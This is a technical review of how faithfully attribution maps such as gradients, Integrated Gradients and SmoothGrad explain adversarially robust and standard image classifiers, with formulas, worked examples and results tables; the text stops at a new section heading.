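# Faithfulness tests of attribution methods on adversarially robust and standard image classifiers

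## Attribution maps, robust training and two meanings of a good explanation

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and assigns the picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "husky" or "goldfish". For an image $x$, the network computes one number per class, called the logit or class score $S_c(x)$. It predicts the class with the highest logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These numbers don't show which parts of the picture mattered. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an array meant to show this by scoring each input pixel's importance to the output for that image. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture.

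In the late 2010s, researchers noticed that attribution maps look much cleaner when the classifier has gone through adversarial training, which makes it resistant to small malicious changes in its input. Clean maps are appealing, but that doesn't mean they describe the classifier more accurately, which is harder to determine.

### Computing a map

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight shows directly how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

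$$M_c(x_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x = x_0}.$$

One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. A colour image has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute derivatives.

Much of the work on robust models uses the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of a logit. For the usual cross-entropy loss $J$ the two are closely related:

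$$\nabla_x J = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\nabla_x S_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients, which is why Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, expect most findings about one to hold for the other.

A gradient exactly describes how a function responds to infinitesimal changes in its input, but it can be badly misleading about larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns no importance to $x$, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

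Several methods are meant to fix this. One of them, Gradient times Input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. In the example above, the product is still zero because the derivative is zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that the multiplication can make an edge in the photograph appear on the map even where the gradient has no edge, and that a pixel with value 0 always gets an attribution of zero. If black is 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark on the map however much the classifier depends on it.

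Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually an all-black one, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$ in the example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels sum to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are used to approximate the integral.

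SmoothGrad goes after a different defect, the speckle that covers most raw gradient maps. It averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \delta_k), \qquad \delta_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The method is based on the idea that derivatives fluctuate at very small scales. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives at one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, with little visible gain beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye and called quantitative evaluation an unsolved problem. They also left open the possibility that the speckled pixels, though seemingly scattered at random, are central to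 the network's decision.

Three more methods recur in the tests. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg and colleagues, 2014), computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass crosses a rectifier (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse map of, for instance, 14 by 14 cells. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses no gradients. It applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, records the class probability for each, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights. A pixel therefore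 scores high if the probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible.

### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has altered each image in the most damaging way available:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

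The inner maximisation is the attack. It usually takes repeated small steps along the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the image back into the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. The outer minimisation then updates the weights using the altered images, and the two alternate throughout training.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$ as measured by a chosen norm, so the same $\epsilon$ means different things under different norms. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

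Robustness usually costs accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the cost on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their figures for $\ell_\infty$ training are old, but the pattern is the one that matters for comparing maps:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy, robust model | Accuracy under attack, robust model | Accuracy under attack, standard model |
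|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The standard model had a clean accuracy of 92.20 per cent. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less, by about two percentage points at the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget, and it improved clean accuracy when there was very little training data.

Tsipras and colleagues argued that robust training may unavoidably reduce accuracy, and built a toy problem in which it provably does. One feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time. Many others are each only weakly correlated with the label, but a classifier that averages them is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature slightly can reverse the average. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must rely on the one strong feature, which limits its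 accuracy to 95 per cent. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that real images are like this. In benchmark test sets, images of different classes are hardly ever close enough together for robustness to require a loss of accuracy, and on that evidence the trade-off is "not intrinsic". For attribution maps, this dispute matters less than the fact that the robust and standard models being compared normally differ in accuracy.

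### Gradients that look like the object

All the later tests build on an observation from the same 2018 work, in which Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient with respect to the pixels for standard and robust models. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling them for display. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients followed the edges and outlines of the object, which had previously taken elaborate post-processing to get out of a network.

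They then changed images along the gradient by much more than the perturbation limit used in training. The altered images looked like noisy versions of the originals when the gradient came from a standard model, but began to look like members of another class when it came from a robust one.

Tsipras and colleagues took the gradients to show which features each model depends on, and concluded that robust models had learned features closer to those of human vision. They argued that people are insensitive to tiny pixel changes, so a model trained to be insensitive to them should end up more like a person. The argument is reasonable, and they described the experiments as "only exploratory", but they assumed that the gradient maps were accurate for both models.

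### Faithful, plausible, stable

Suppose a classifier labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow in the background. Most people would prefer an attribution map that marks the dog to one that marks the snow, even though only the second shows what the classifier used.

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately a map shows what the model's output depends on, from plausibility, which is how well the map matches what a person thinks should matter. The map of the snow is faithful but implausible, while the map of the dog is plausible but unfaithful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, use the same husky example to warn that Guided Backpropagation can highlight the animal whatever caused the error, because the method partly reconstructs the input image. Petsiuk and colleagues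 point out that if a classifier recognises cars by the road under them, a test that uses human-drawn boxes penalises a map for correctly marking the road.

A third property is stability, which Nielsen and colleagues discuss under the name sensitivity. A map is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Stability is different from faithfulness, though the two are easy to confuse because an explanation that changes erratically seems untrustworthy. A map that marks the centre of every picture is perfectly stable but contains no information about the model. And if a network's derivatives differ sharply between two images that look the same, a faithful map of those derivatives must also differ sharply.

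For any model, robust or standard, the input gradient is by definition correct about infinitesimal changes to the input. It can be more or less faithful only as a description of larger changes, such as removing a pixel. Most people read heatmaps as describing these larger changes, and most faithfulness tests evaluate them that way.

### One method, two models

Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty of the comparison using a score $\mu(f, g)$ for how accurately an attribution method $g$ describes a model $f$. Nearly all earlier work held $f$ fixed and looked for a better $g$, whereas testing whether robust training improves maps means holding $g$ fixed and varying $f$. Their strict criterion for an improvement was that the lowest-scoring robust model should beat the highest-scoring standard one. They reported scores that mostly rose with the strength of the training attack.

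Varying $f$ removes a protection that ordinary comparisons enjoy. Sundararajan and colleagues complained that no empirical test they could think of would separate a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model, or either of them from the artefacts of altering the image. While the model stays the same, its oddities at least bear on every method under comparison. Once the model changes, a difference in score may come from the map or from the model, and so may a difference in looks. A cleaner map from a robust model therefore has three possible explanations:

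1. The robust model relies on more visible features. Both maps are equally accurate, and they differ because the models differ.
2. The same attribution method describes the robust model more accurately than it describes the standard one.
3. The map only looks better. It is no more accurate, and its visual appeal is no guide to what the robust model depends on.

Only explanation 1 applies in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Both classifiers are linear, so each one's input gradient equals its weights and is exact. The standard classifier's map spreads over many faint features and the robust classifier's map is concentrated on one, but the two maps are equally faithful. Explanation 2 could hold if a robust model's output changes more evenly with its input, since a derivative taken at one point would then stay valid over a longer distance. Explanation 3 has a precedent in Guided Backpropagation,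 whose sharp pictures come in large part from the input image. The explanations can also be true together, in different proportions for different models.

Any test that tries to tell them apart needs a baseline inside each model, such as its accuracy when random pixels are blacked out. Suppose that blacking out the top-ranked fifth of the pixels lowers a standard model's accuracy from 90 to 30 per cent and a robust model's from 80 to 40, while blacking out a random fifth lowers them to 35 and 75. The robust model's map did 35 points better than chance, and the standard model's map did only 5 points better. The standard model's accuracy fell further mainly because the model is fragile to losing any pixels.

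Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the result of a random ranking from every score. Nielsen and colleagues, whose robust models are noise-trained or Bayesian rather than adversarially trained, divide by it. They had good reason to normalise the scores, because the standard network reached 84 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other two reached 70 and 68 per cent. The choice between subtraction and division affects the results, because division magnifies small differences where the random ranking has already brought accuracy close to zero.

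Comparison with a random ranking does not cancel every difference between two models. Deleting pixels in random order removes isolated pixels, while following a smooth attribution map removes whole patches, and the two can affect a model differently. Petsiuk and colleagues built RISE's masks from large, soft-edged blobs because masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack and sharply change the model's confidence by itself. A standard model is more vulnerable to this than a robust one, so its random baseline may overstate how much information the missing pixels carried.

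## Why gradients of robust models look cleaner

Researchers have proposed four main ways adversarial training could make the input gradient look cleaner. The gradient may come to resemble the image, line up with the direction to the nearest decision boundary, stay within the directions in which real images vary, or concentrate on fewer pixels. Any of these would help explain why people prefer robust models' attribution maps, but they have different implications for faithfulness.

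### Alignment with the image

When people call a map clean, they often mean that parts of the photograph reappear in it. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance with a quantity they called alignment,

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla S(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|},$$

where $S$ is the logit of the predicted class. Alignment is the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. They defined a classifier's robustness at $x$ as the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the classifier puts in another class.

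For a linear two-class classifier that classifies by the sign of $S(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$, alignment equals robustness, the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Take a two-pixel image, $x = (3, 4)$. If the weights are $z = (2, -1)$, the score is $6 - 4 = 2$ and the alignment is $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.89$. The shortest path to the boundary is a step of length 0.89 directly against the weights, to $(2.2, 4.4)$, where the score is zero. If the weights are $(3, 4)$, the score is 25, and alignment and distance are both 5. No weights can give a larger distance, because every such boundary passes through the all-zero image, which is 5 away. The linear classifier that is most robust at this image therefore has a gradient that is a copy of the image.

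Both gradients describe their classifiers exactly. In the linear case, then, this mechanism predicts a more plausible map and no change in faithfulness.

The link weakens once the score contains a constant. Adding $b = 10$ to the score with weights $(2, -1)$ moves the boundary to a distance of $12/\sqrt5 \approx 5.4$, while the gradient and the alignment stay as they were. A deep network has many such constants (its biases) and usually more than two classes. Etmann and colleagues derived a bound that shows both effects:

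$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;+\; \|x\|\cdot\|\bar g^\dagger - \bar g\| \;+\; \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear around $x$. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the difference between that logit and its closest rival. A bar marks a vector rescaled to length one, and $\beta^\dagger$ is the part of the logit difference that comes from the biases. A robust network must have an aligned gradient if the last two terms are small, but not necessarily if they are large.

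Etmann and colleagues tested this on 16 MNIST networks and on a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image classifier) that they fine-tuned to several levels of robustness on ImageNet. They made the networks robust by penalising large loss gradients rather than by adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single network, images farther from the boundary had better-aligned gradients on MNIST, but ImageNet showed no visible correlation. The median inner product between image and gradient on ImageNet was also close to zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The alignment measure doesn't show this because it takes the absolute value. The mechanism therefore explains the trend across ImageNet models much better than it explains any individual map.

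The same experiments also hint at an effect on faithfulness. In a ReLU network, the Gradient times Input scores sum to the logit minus the contribution of the biases, so a smaller bias term means the map accounts for more of the output. The first two-term bound adds this bias term to the alignment computed from $g^\dagger$. As the networks became more robust, the alignment's share of the bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 on ImageNet but fell on MNIST. Even on ImageNet, the gain is limited, because a map can have the right total and still divide it wrongly among the pixels.

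Alignment is also a crude measure of what people see. It depends on how the pixel values are shifted and normalised, and black areas of an MNIST image add nothing to the inner product, even if the map correctly marks a missing stroke there. Etmann and colleagues warned against equating alignment with interpretability.

### Normals of the decision boundary

A second mechanism is directly relevant to faithfulness. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argued that an explanation of a classification should describe the decision boundary, the surface where two classes score equally. A linear classifier's gradient is normal (perpendicular) to its single flat boundary.

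In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given image. All the images that share one pattern of on and off units form an activation region, inside which the network is exactly linear and the gradient is constant. That gradient is perpendicular to the surface where the region's linear function would give two classes equal scores if it were extended indefinitely. If the region ends before that surface, there may be no decision boundary there.

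A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Let the class depend on the sign of

$$S(x_1, x_2) = 2 + \max(0, x_2) - 4\max(0, 1 - x_1).$$

At the point $(1.2, 1)$ the score is 3 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so a gradient map assigns all the importance to $x_2$. But lowering $x_2$ cannot change the class, because the score stays at 2 or above. Lowering $x_1$ below 0.25 does change it. The nearest boundary point, at about $(0.31, 0.78)$, is 0.92 away. The boundary there is perpendicular to $(4, 1)$, and no part of the boundary is perpendicular to $(0, 1)$.

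Wang, Fredrikson and Datta pointed to a sign of this in real networks, where attacks that recompute the gradient after every small step usually beat an attack that follows the first gradient all the way.

Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the gradient can be trusted. Suppose that within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point, no farther away than $\delta$, and let $n$ be the gradient at $x'$. Then

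$$\|n - \nabla S(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This follows immediately from the assumption. The substantive claim is that adversarial training makes $\lambda$ small enough to matter. That is not guaranteed, because the same training also pushes the boundary away, which loosens the bound. In their ImageNet experiments, the nearest boundary point the attacks found was on average 0.55 away for the standard model and 2.62 away for a model trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

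They measured the gap between $n$ and $\nabla S(x)$ in ResNet-50 models, using 1,500 correctly classified images from ImageNet and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Finding the exact nearest boundary point takes too much computation, so they ran several attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. On ImageNet, the average gap was 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 for the $\ell_2$ model. Two $\ell_\infty$ models, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, had gaps of 2.25 and 1.61. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 59.9 to 1.23.

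These figures suggest that a robust model's gradient gives much more information about what it would take to change the decision, but some of the fall in the gap, possibly much of it, could come from shorter gradients that are no better directed. The gap is a raw distance between two gradients, with no stated correction for their lengths, and robust training tends to shrink gradients because the output has to stay steady under attack. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 45 degrees are 7.7 apart, while two vectors of length 0.5 at right angles are only 0.7 apart. Comparing the angles would settle whether the robust model's gradients are better directed. If they are, that would be a real gain in faithfulness, because the decision boundary is a finite distance away.

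A smaller problem is that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta used the gradient of a single logit at the boundary point as $n$. With more than two classes, the true normal is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which Etmann and colleagues called $g^\dagger$.

### Cleaner maps without robust training

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta proposed two attribution methods that use the decision boundary directly. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at $x'$, the nearest point on the boundary, instead of at the image $x$. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the Integrated Gradients formula with $x'$ as the baseline instead of a black image. Its path is short, and it collects the gradients of the activation regions between the image and the nearest boundary.

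They scored the maps against hand-drawn boxes around the objects in the 1,500 ImageNet images. In the table, "energy in box" is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. "Overlap" is the area shared by the box and the positive pixels, divided by the area of their union. "Positive share" is the positive attribution inside the box divided by the total absolute attribution there.

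| Model and map | Energy in box | Overlap | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, gradient | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Standard, gradient at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Standard, Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Standard, boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Robust ($\ell_2$, budget 3), gradient | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Robust, Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
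| Robust, boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients improved every score on the standard model, so changing the attribution method can produce part of the clean look without retraining the classifier. SmoothGrad matched it on energy in the bounding box, at 0.55, but both scored lower on that measure than the robust model's plain gradient.

The increase in positive share from 0.51 to 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. An attack moves pixels against the gradient, so the difference $x - x'$ tends to have the same sign as the gradient, and their product is mostly positive wherever the pixel lies. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also suspected that the choice of reference point contributed to this score.

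The second row of the table is evidence against the boundary explanation. If standard maps looked bad because their gradients missed the nearest boundary, the gradient taken at the boundary should have looked better, and it did not. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta concluded that a single piece of boundary carries too little information and that a good map must combine several. Another possibility is that the standard model's boundary faces in directions that look like noise, in which case a noisy map is correct.

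All these scores use boxes drawn by people, so they measure plausibility. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found many boxes that missed relevant objects or were too large.

They also proved that, for a single-layer network, smoothing a classifier with Gaussian noise brings its gradient closer to the gradient at the boundary. The gradient of the smoothed classifier is exactly the SmoothGrad map of the original. This may explain why SmoothGrad maps resemble robust ones, but it also means that SmoothGrad explains the smoothed network, which may behave differently from the original.

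### The image manifold

Almost every possible array of pixel values looks like static. Realistic images are thought to lie on or near the image manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The directions in which an image can change slightly and remain realistic make up the manifold's tangent space at that image. If adversarial training keeps gradients near this tangent space, they should look like changes to the object instead of noise.

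Kim and colleagues' conjecture about why this happens builds on the "boundary tilting" view of adversarial examples that Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016. Suppose that two classes lie at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, while $x_2$ stays within 0.01 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$ gets every example right, but its boundary is tilted. At $(1, 0)$, a step of about 0.1, almost all of it in $x_2$, changes the predicted class and leads to a value of $x_2$ that no real example has. If the classifier uses $x_1$ alone, the smallest step that changes the prediction has length 1 and points towards the other class. Adversarial training with a budget of, say, 0.5 rules out the tilted classifier but allows the one that uses $x_1$ alone.

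Both gradients are again exact, but they differ in how well they predict the effect of larger changes. The tilted classifier's gradient, $(1, 10)$, ranks $x_2$ far above $x_1$. Yet replacing $x_2$ with its average value of zero changes the score by at most 0.1, while doing the same to $x_1$ changes it by 1. The tilted classifier's gradient map therefore gets the order wrong, and the upright classifier's map gets it right. For changes that stay among realistic inputs, the mechanism predicts a map that is both more plausible and more faithful. The advantage depends on that restriction. Replacing $x_2$ with $-1$, a value that never occurs in the data, changes the tilted classifier's answer, so its map is correct for that change.

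Kim and colleagues made the conjecture to explain their measurements on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On each dataset they had trained a VAE-GAN, a generative network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds a realistic image from it. They used the distance between an adversarial example and its rebuilt version as a measure of the example's distance from the manifold. Attacks on robust networks produced examples closer to the manifold than attacks on standard networks did, and training against stronger attacks reduced the distance further. They cautioned that sharpness alone does not make a gradient accurate, so they tested accuracy separately by removing pixels and retraining.

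Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the gradients themselves. They trained a generative network on MNIST and sampled a new dataset from it, so that they could compute the tangent space at every image exactly. For a map $E$, they reported the fraction in tangent space,

$$\frac{\|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal T_x} E\|}{\|E\|},$$

which is 1 for a map that lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it. Even a random vector has an expected fraction of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold and $d$ the number of pixels. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}024$, that is 0.1. The standard model's gradients averaged 0.31 and the robust model's 0.68, while Gradient times Input on the standard model reached 0.40. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget also raised the fraction on the other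 datasets they compared. A fraction of 0.68 is still far from complete alignment: such a gradient has only 46 per cent of its squared length in the tangent space.

Accuracy alone does not produce this alignment. In an untrained network, the gradient was no closer to the tangent space than a random vector. It moved closer early in training, then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more tightly. Adversarial training prevented this drift. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients in the tangent space for about half of its inputs and at right angles to it for the other half.

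In 600 comparisons of the tangent and perpendicular parts of the same map, participants who knew nothing about attribution methods picked the tangent part as more structured 580 times and never picked the perpendicular part. When they compared two different maps of one image, they chose the map with the larger fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions were close, at 0.38 and 0.32.

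But the fraction of an attribution map that lies in tangent space measures how the map relates to the data, not to the classifier. A random direction in the tangent space looks structured even though it contains no information about any model. Bordt and colleagues therefore treated alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and said that it could not replace other tests. They also ran a remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image and measures how much accuracy a newly trained network loses. On the generated MNIST data, a ranking based on the tangent space alone, without using any classifier, beat all the attribution methods they tried.

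Whether alignment is necessary depends on what an explanation is for. Bordt and colleagues would not call the perpendicular components explanations "even if they were highly salient to the model". By that standard, an accurate map of a classifier that relies on static-like patterns does not count as an explanation. This makes plausibility part of the definition and excludes patterns that anyone checking a model for faults would want to see.

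### Robustness on and off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected the look of the gradient to the behaviour of the model. Add a small amount of random noise $u$ to an image, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it that points off the manifold. With $f$ as the model's output for one class and $P_x$ as the projection onto the tangent space, they proved that

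$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb E\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb E\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} = \frac{\|\nabla f - P_x\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The left side is the model's sensitivity to off-manifold noise relative to its sensitivity to all noise. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. A gradient that keeps to the manifold is therefore the same thing as a model that ignores small off-manifold changes. On this account, the robust map looks better because the model is different, and both models' gradients are equally accurate about tiny changes.

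Adversarial training favours some directions over others, even though its attack treats them all alike. Srinivas and colleagues explained this by the other half of the training objective, which rewards correct answers. The model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity off the manifold without losing accuracy, because there are no training images there. They regarded this argument as informal.

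The difference between sensitivity on and off the image manifold also explains why gradients stop looking clean when the perturbation budget is too large. The experiments used small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder, another network that compresses and rebuilds images, estimated the manifold's tangent spaces. Without robust training, the models were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the models also became insensitive along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. By then the training is erasing the differences between classes, so the gradient loses the features that made it recognisable.

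To measure the visual effect, Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of how to change the pixels to make the image more probable. A diffusion model is a generative network that removes noise from images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares images through the internal activations of a trained network and is meant to match human judgement. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined, including on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet. Because the diffusion model's estimate does not depend on the classifier, the gradients at the peak are the most plausible but not necessarily the most faithful.

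The theory goes further than realism, because a realistic change can be irrelevant to the class. In a picture of a cat on a sofa, changing the sofa gives another realistic picture but should not affect a choice between cat and dog. Srinivas and colleagues called the part of the image that carries information about the class the signal, and the rest the distractor. They showed that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely in the signal:

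$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j).$$

A distractor contributes equally to the first term and to the average subtracted from it, so its contribution cancels. If a robust model approaches this ideal, its map marks the object because the model depends on the object.

They tested this on MNIST digits with a letter "A" placed above or below each one. The standard model was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for the robust model. Most of their other measurements concern the wider manifold of realistic images, so good results on them do not show that a model ignores the background. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, likewise warn that alignment with an image generator's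 manifold differs from alignment with the signal. The distinction can disappear in a dataset with many varied classes, where the background may itself predict the class and even an ideal gradient would then mark the whole picture.

More recent work supports parts of the manifold account. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the excessive dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", and finds that more robust networks have lower-dimensional ones. This manifold is roughly the set of inputs that the network accepts as a given concept. In image generation, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer images towards a class. It argues that these gradients aren't arbitrary because the attack used in training depends on them. Successful steering is evidence that the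 gradients point towards realistic changes, but it doesn't establish that they rank pixels correctly by importance.

### Sparsity

Speckle also disappears if most pixels simply receive a score near zero. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, showed why $\ell_\infty$ training should have this effect in a one-layer model. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be $h(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$ for an increasing convex function $h$. The worst attack shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ against its weight, which turns the loss into

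$$h\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big).$$

Every weight now incurs a penalty of $\epsilon$ per unit of size, whether or not its feature is useful. The strength of feature $i$ is $a_i = \mathbb E[y x_i]$, its average agreement with the label. For centred features, Chalasani and colleagues proved that if a feature is independent of the others given the label, and its weight already has the correct sign, the weight's expected growth in one training step is at most proportional to $|a_i| - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, training pushes the weight of a feature of strength 0.05 towards zero, while a feature of strength 0.3 can keep its weight. An $\ell_2$ attack would add $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ instead, which shrinks weights but has no comparable tendency to drive the weak ones to zero.

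They measured sparsity with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. For $d$ attribution scores, take absolute values, sort them from smallest to largest as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(d)}$, and compute

$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

Four equal scores give 0. The scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 give 0.375, and a single non-zero score among four gives 0.75. A map with thousands of pixels and only one non-zero score gives a value very close to 1.

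Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with $\ell_1$ regularisation, the usual way to make a model's weights sparse. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients over a standard model, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets. The models were deep networks for the first three datasets, which contain images, and logistic regressions for the last two, which contain tabular data.

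| Dataset | Adversarial training | $\ell_1$ regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

In logistic regression, where sparse weights directly produce sparse attributions, the two methods did about equally well. In the deep networks, only adversarial training made much difference, so sparse weights probably don't explain the sparser maps there. The proof doesn't explain them either, because it covers only one-layer networks.

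In the one-layer model, as in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust map is sparser because the classifier has stopped using weak features. The Gini index is calculated from the map alone, so it cannot show whether the maps of deep networks are sparser for the same reason. Chalasani and colleagues also proved that in one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with a penalty on how much Integrated Gradients can change under a small perturbation. This penalty makes the maps stable but not necessarily faithful.

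People do not always like sparse saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants often called maps from adversarially trained models "sharper but incomplete" and complained that they left out structure around the object.

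## Randomising weights and labels

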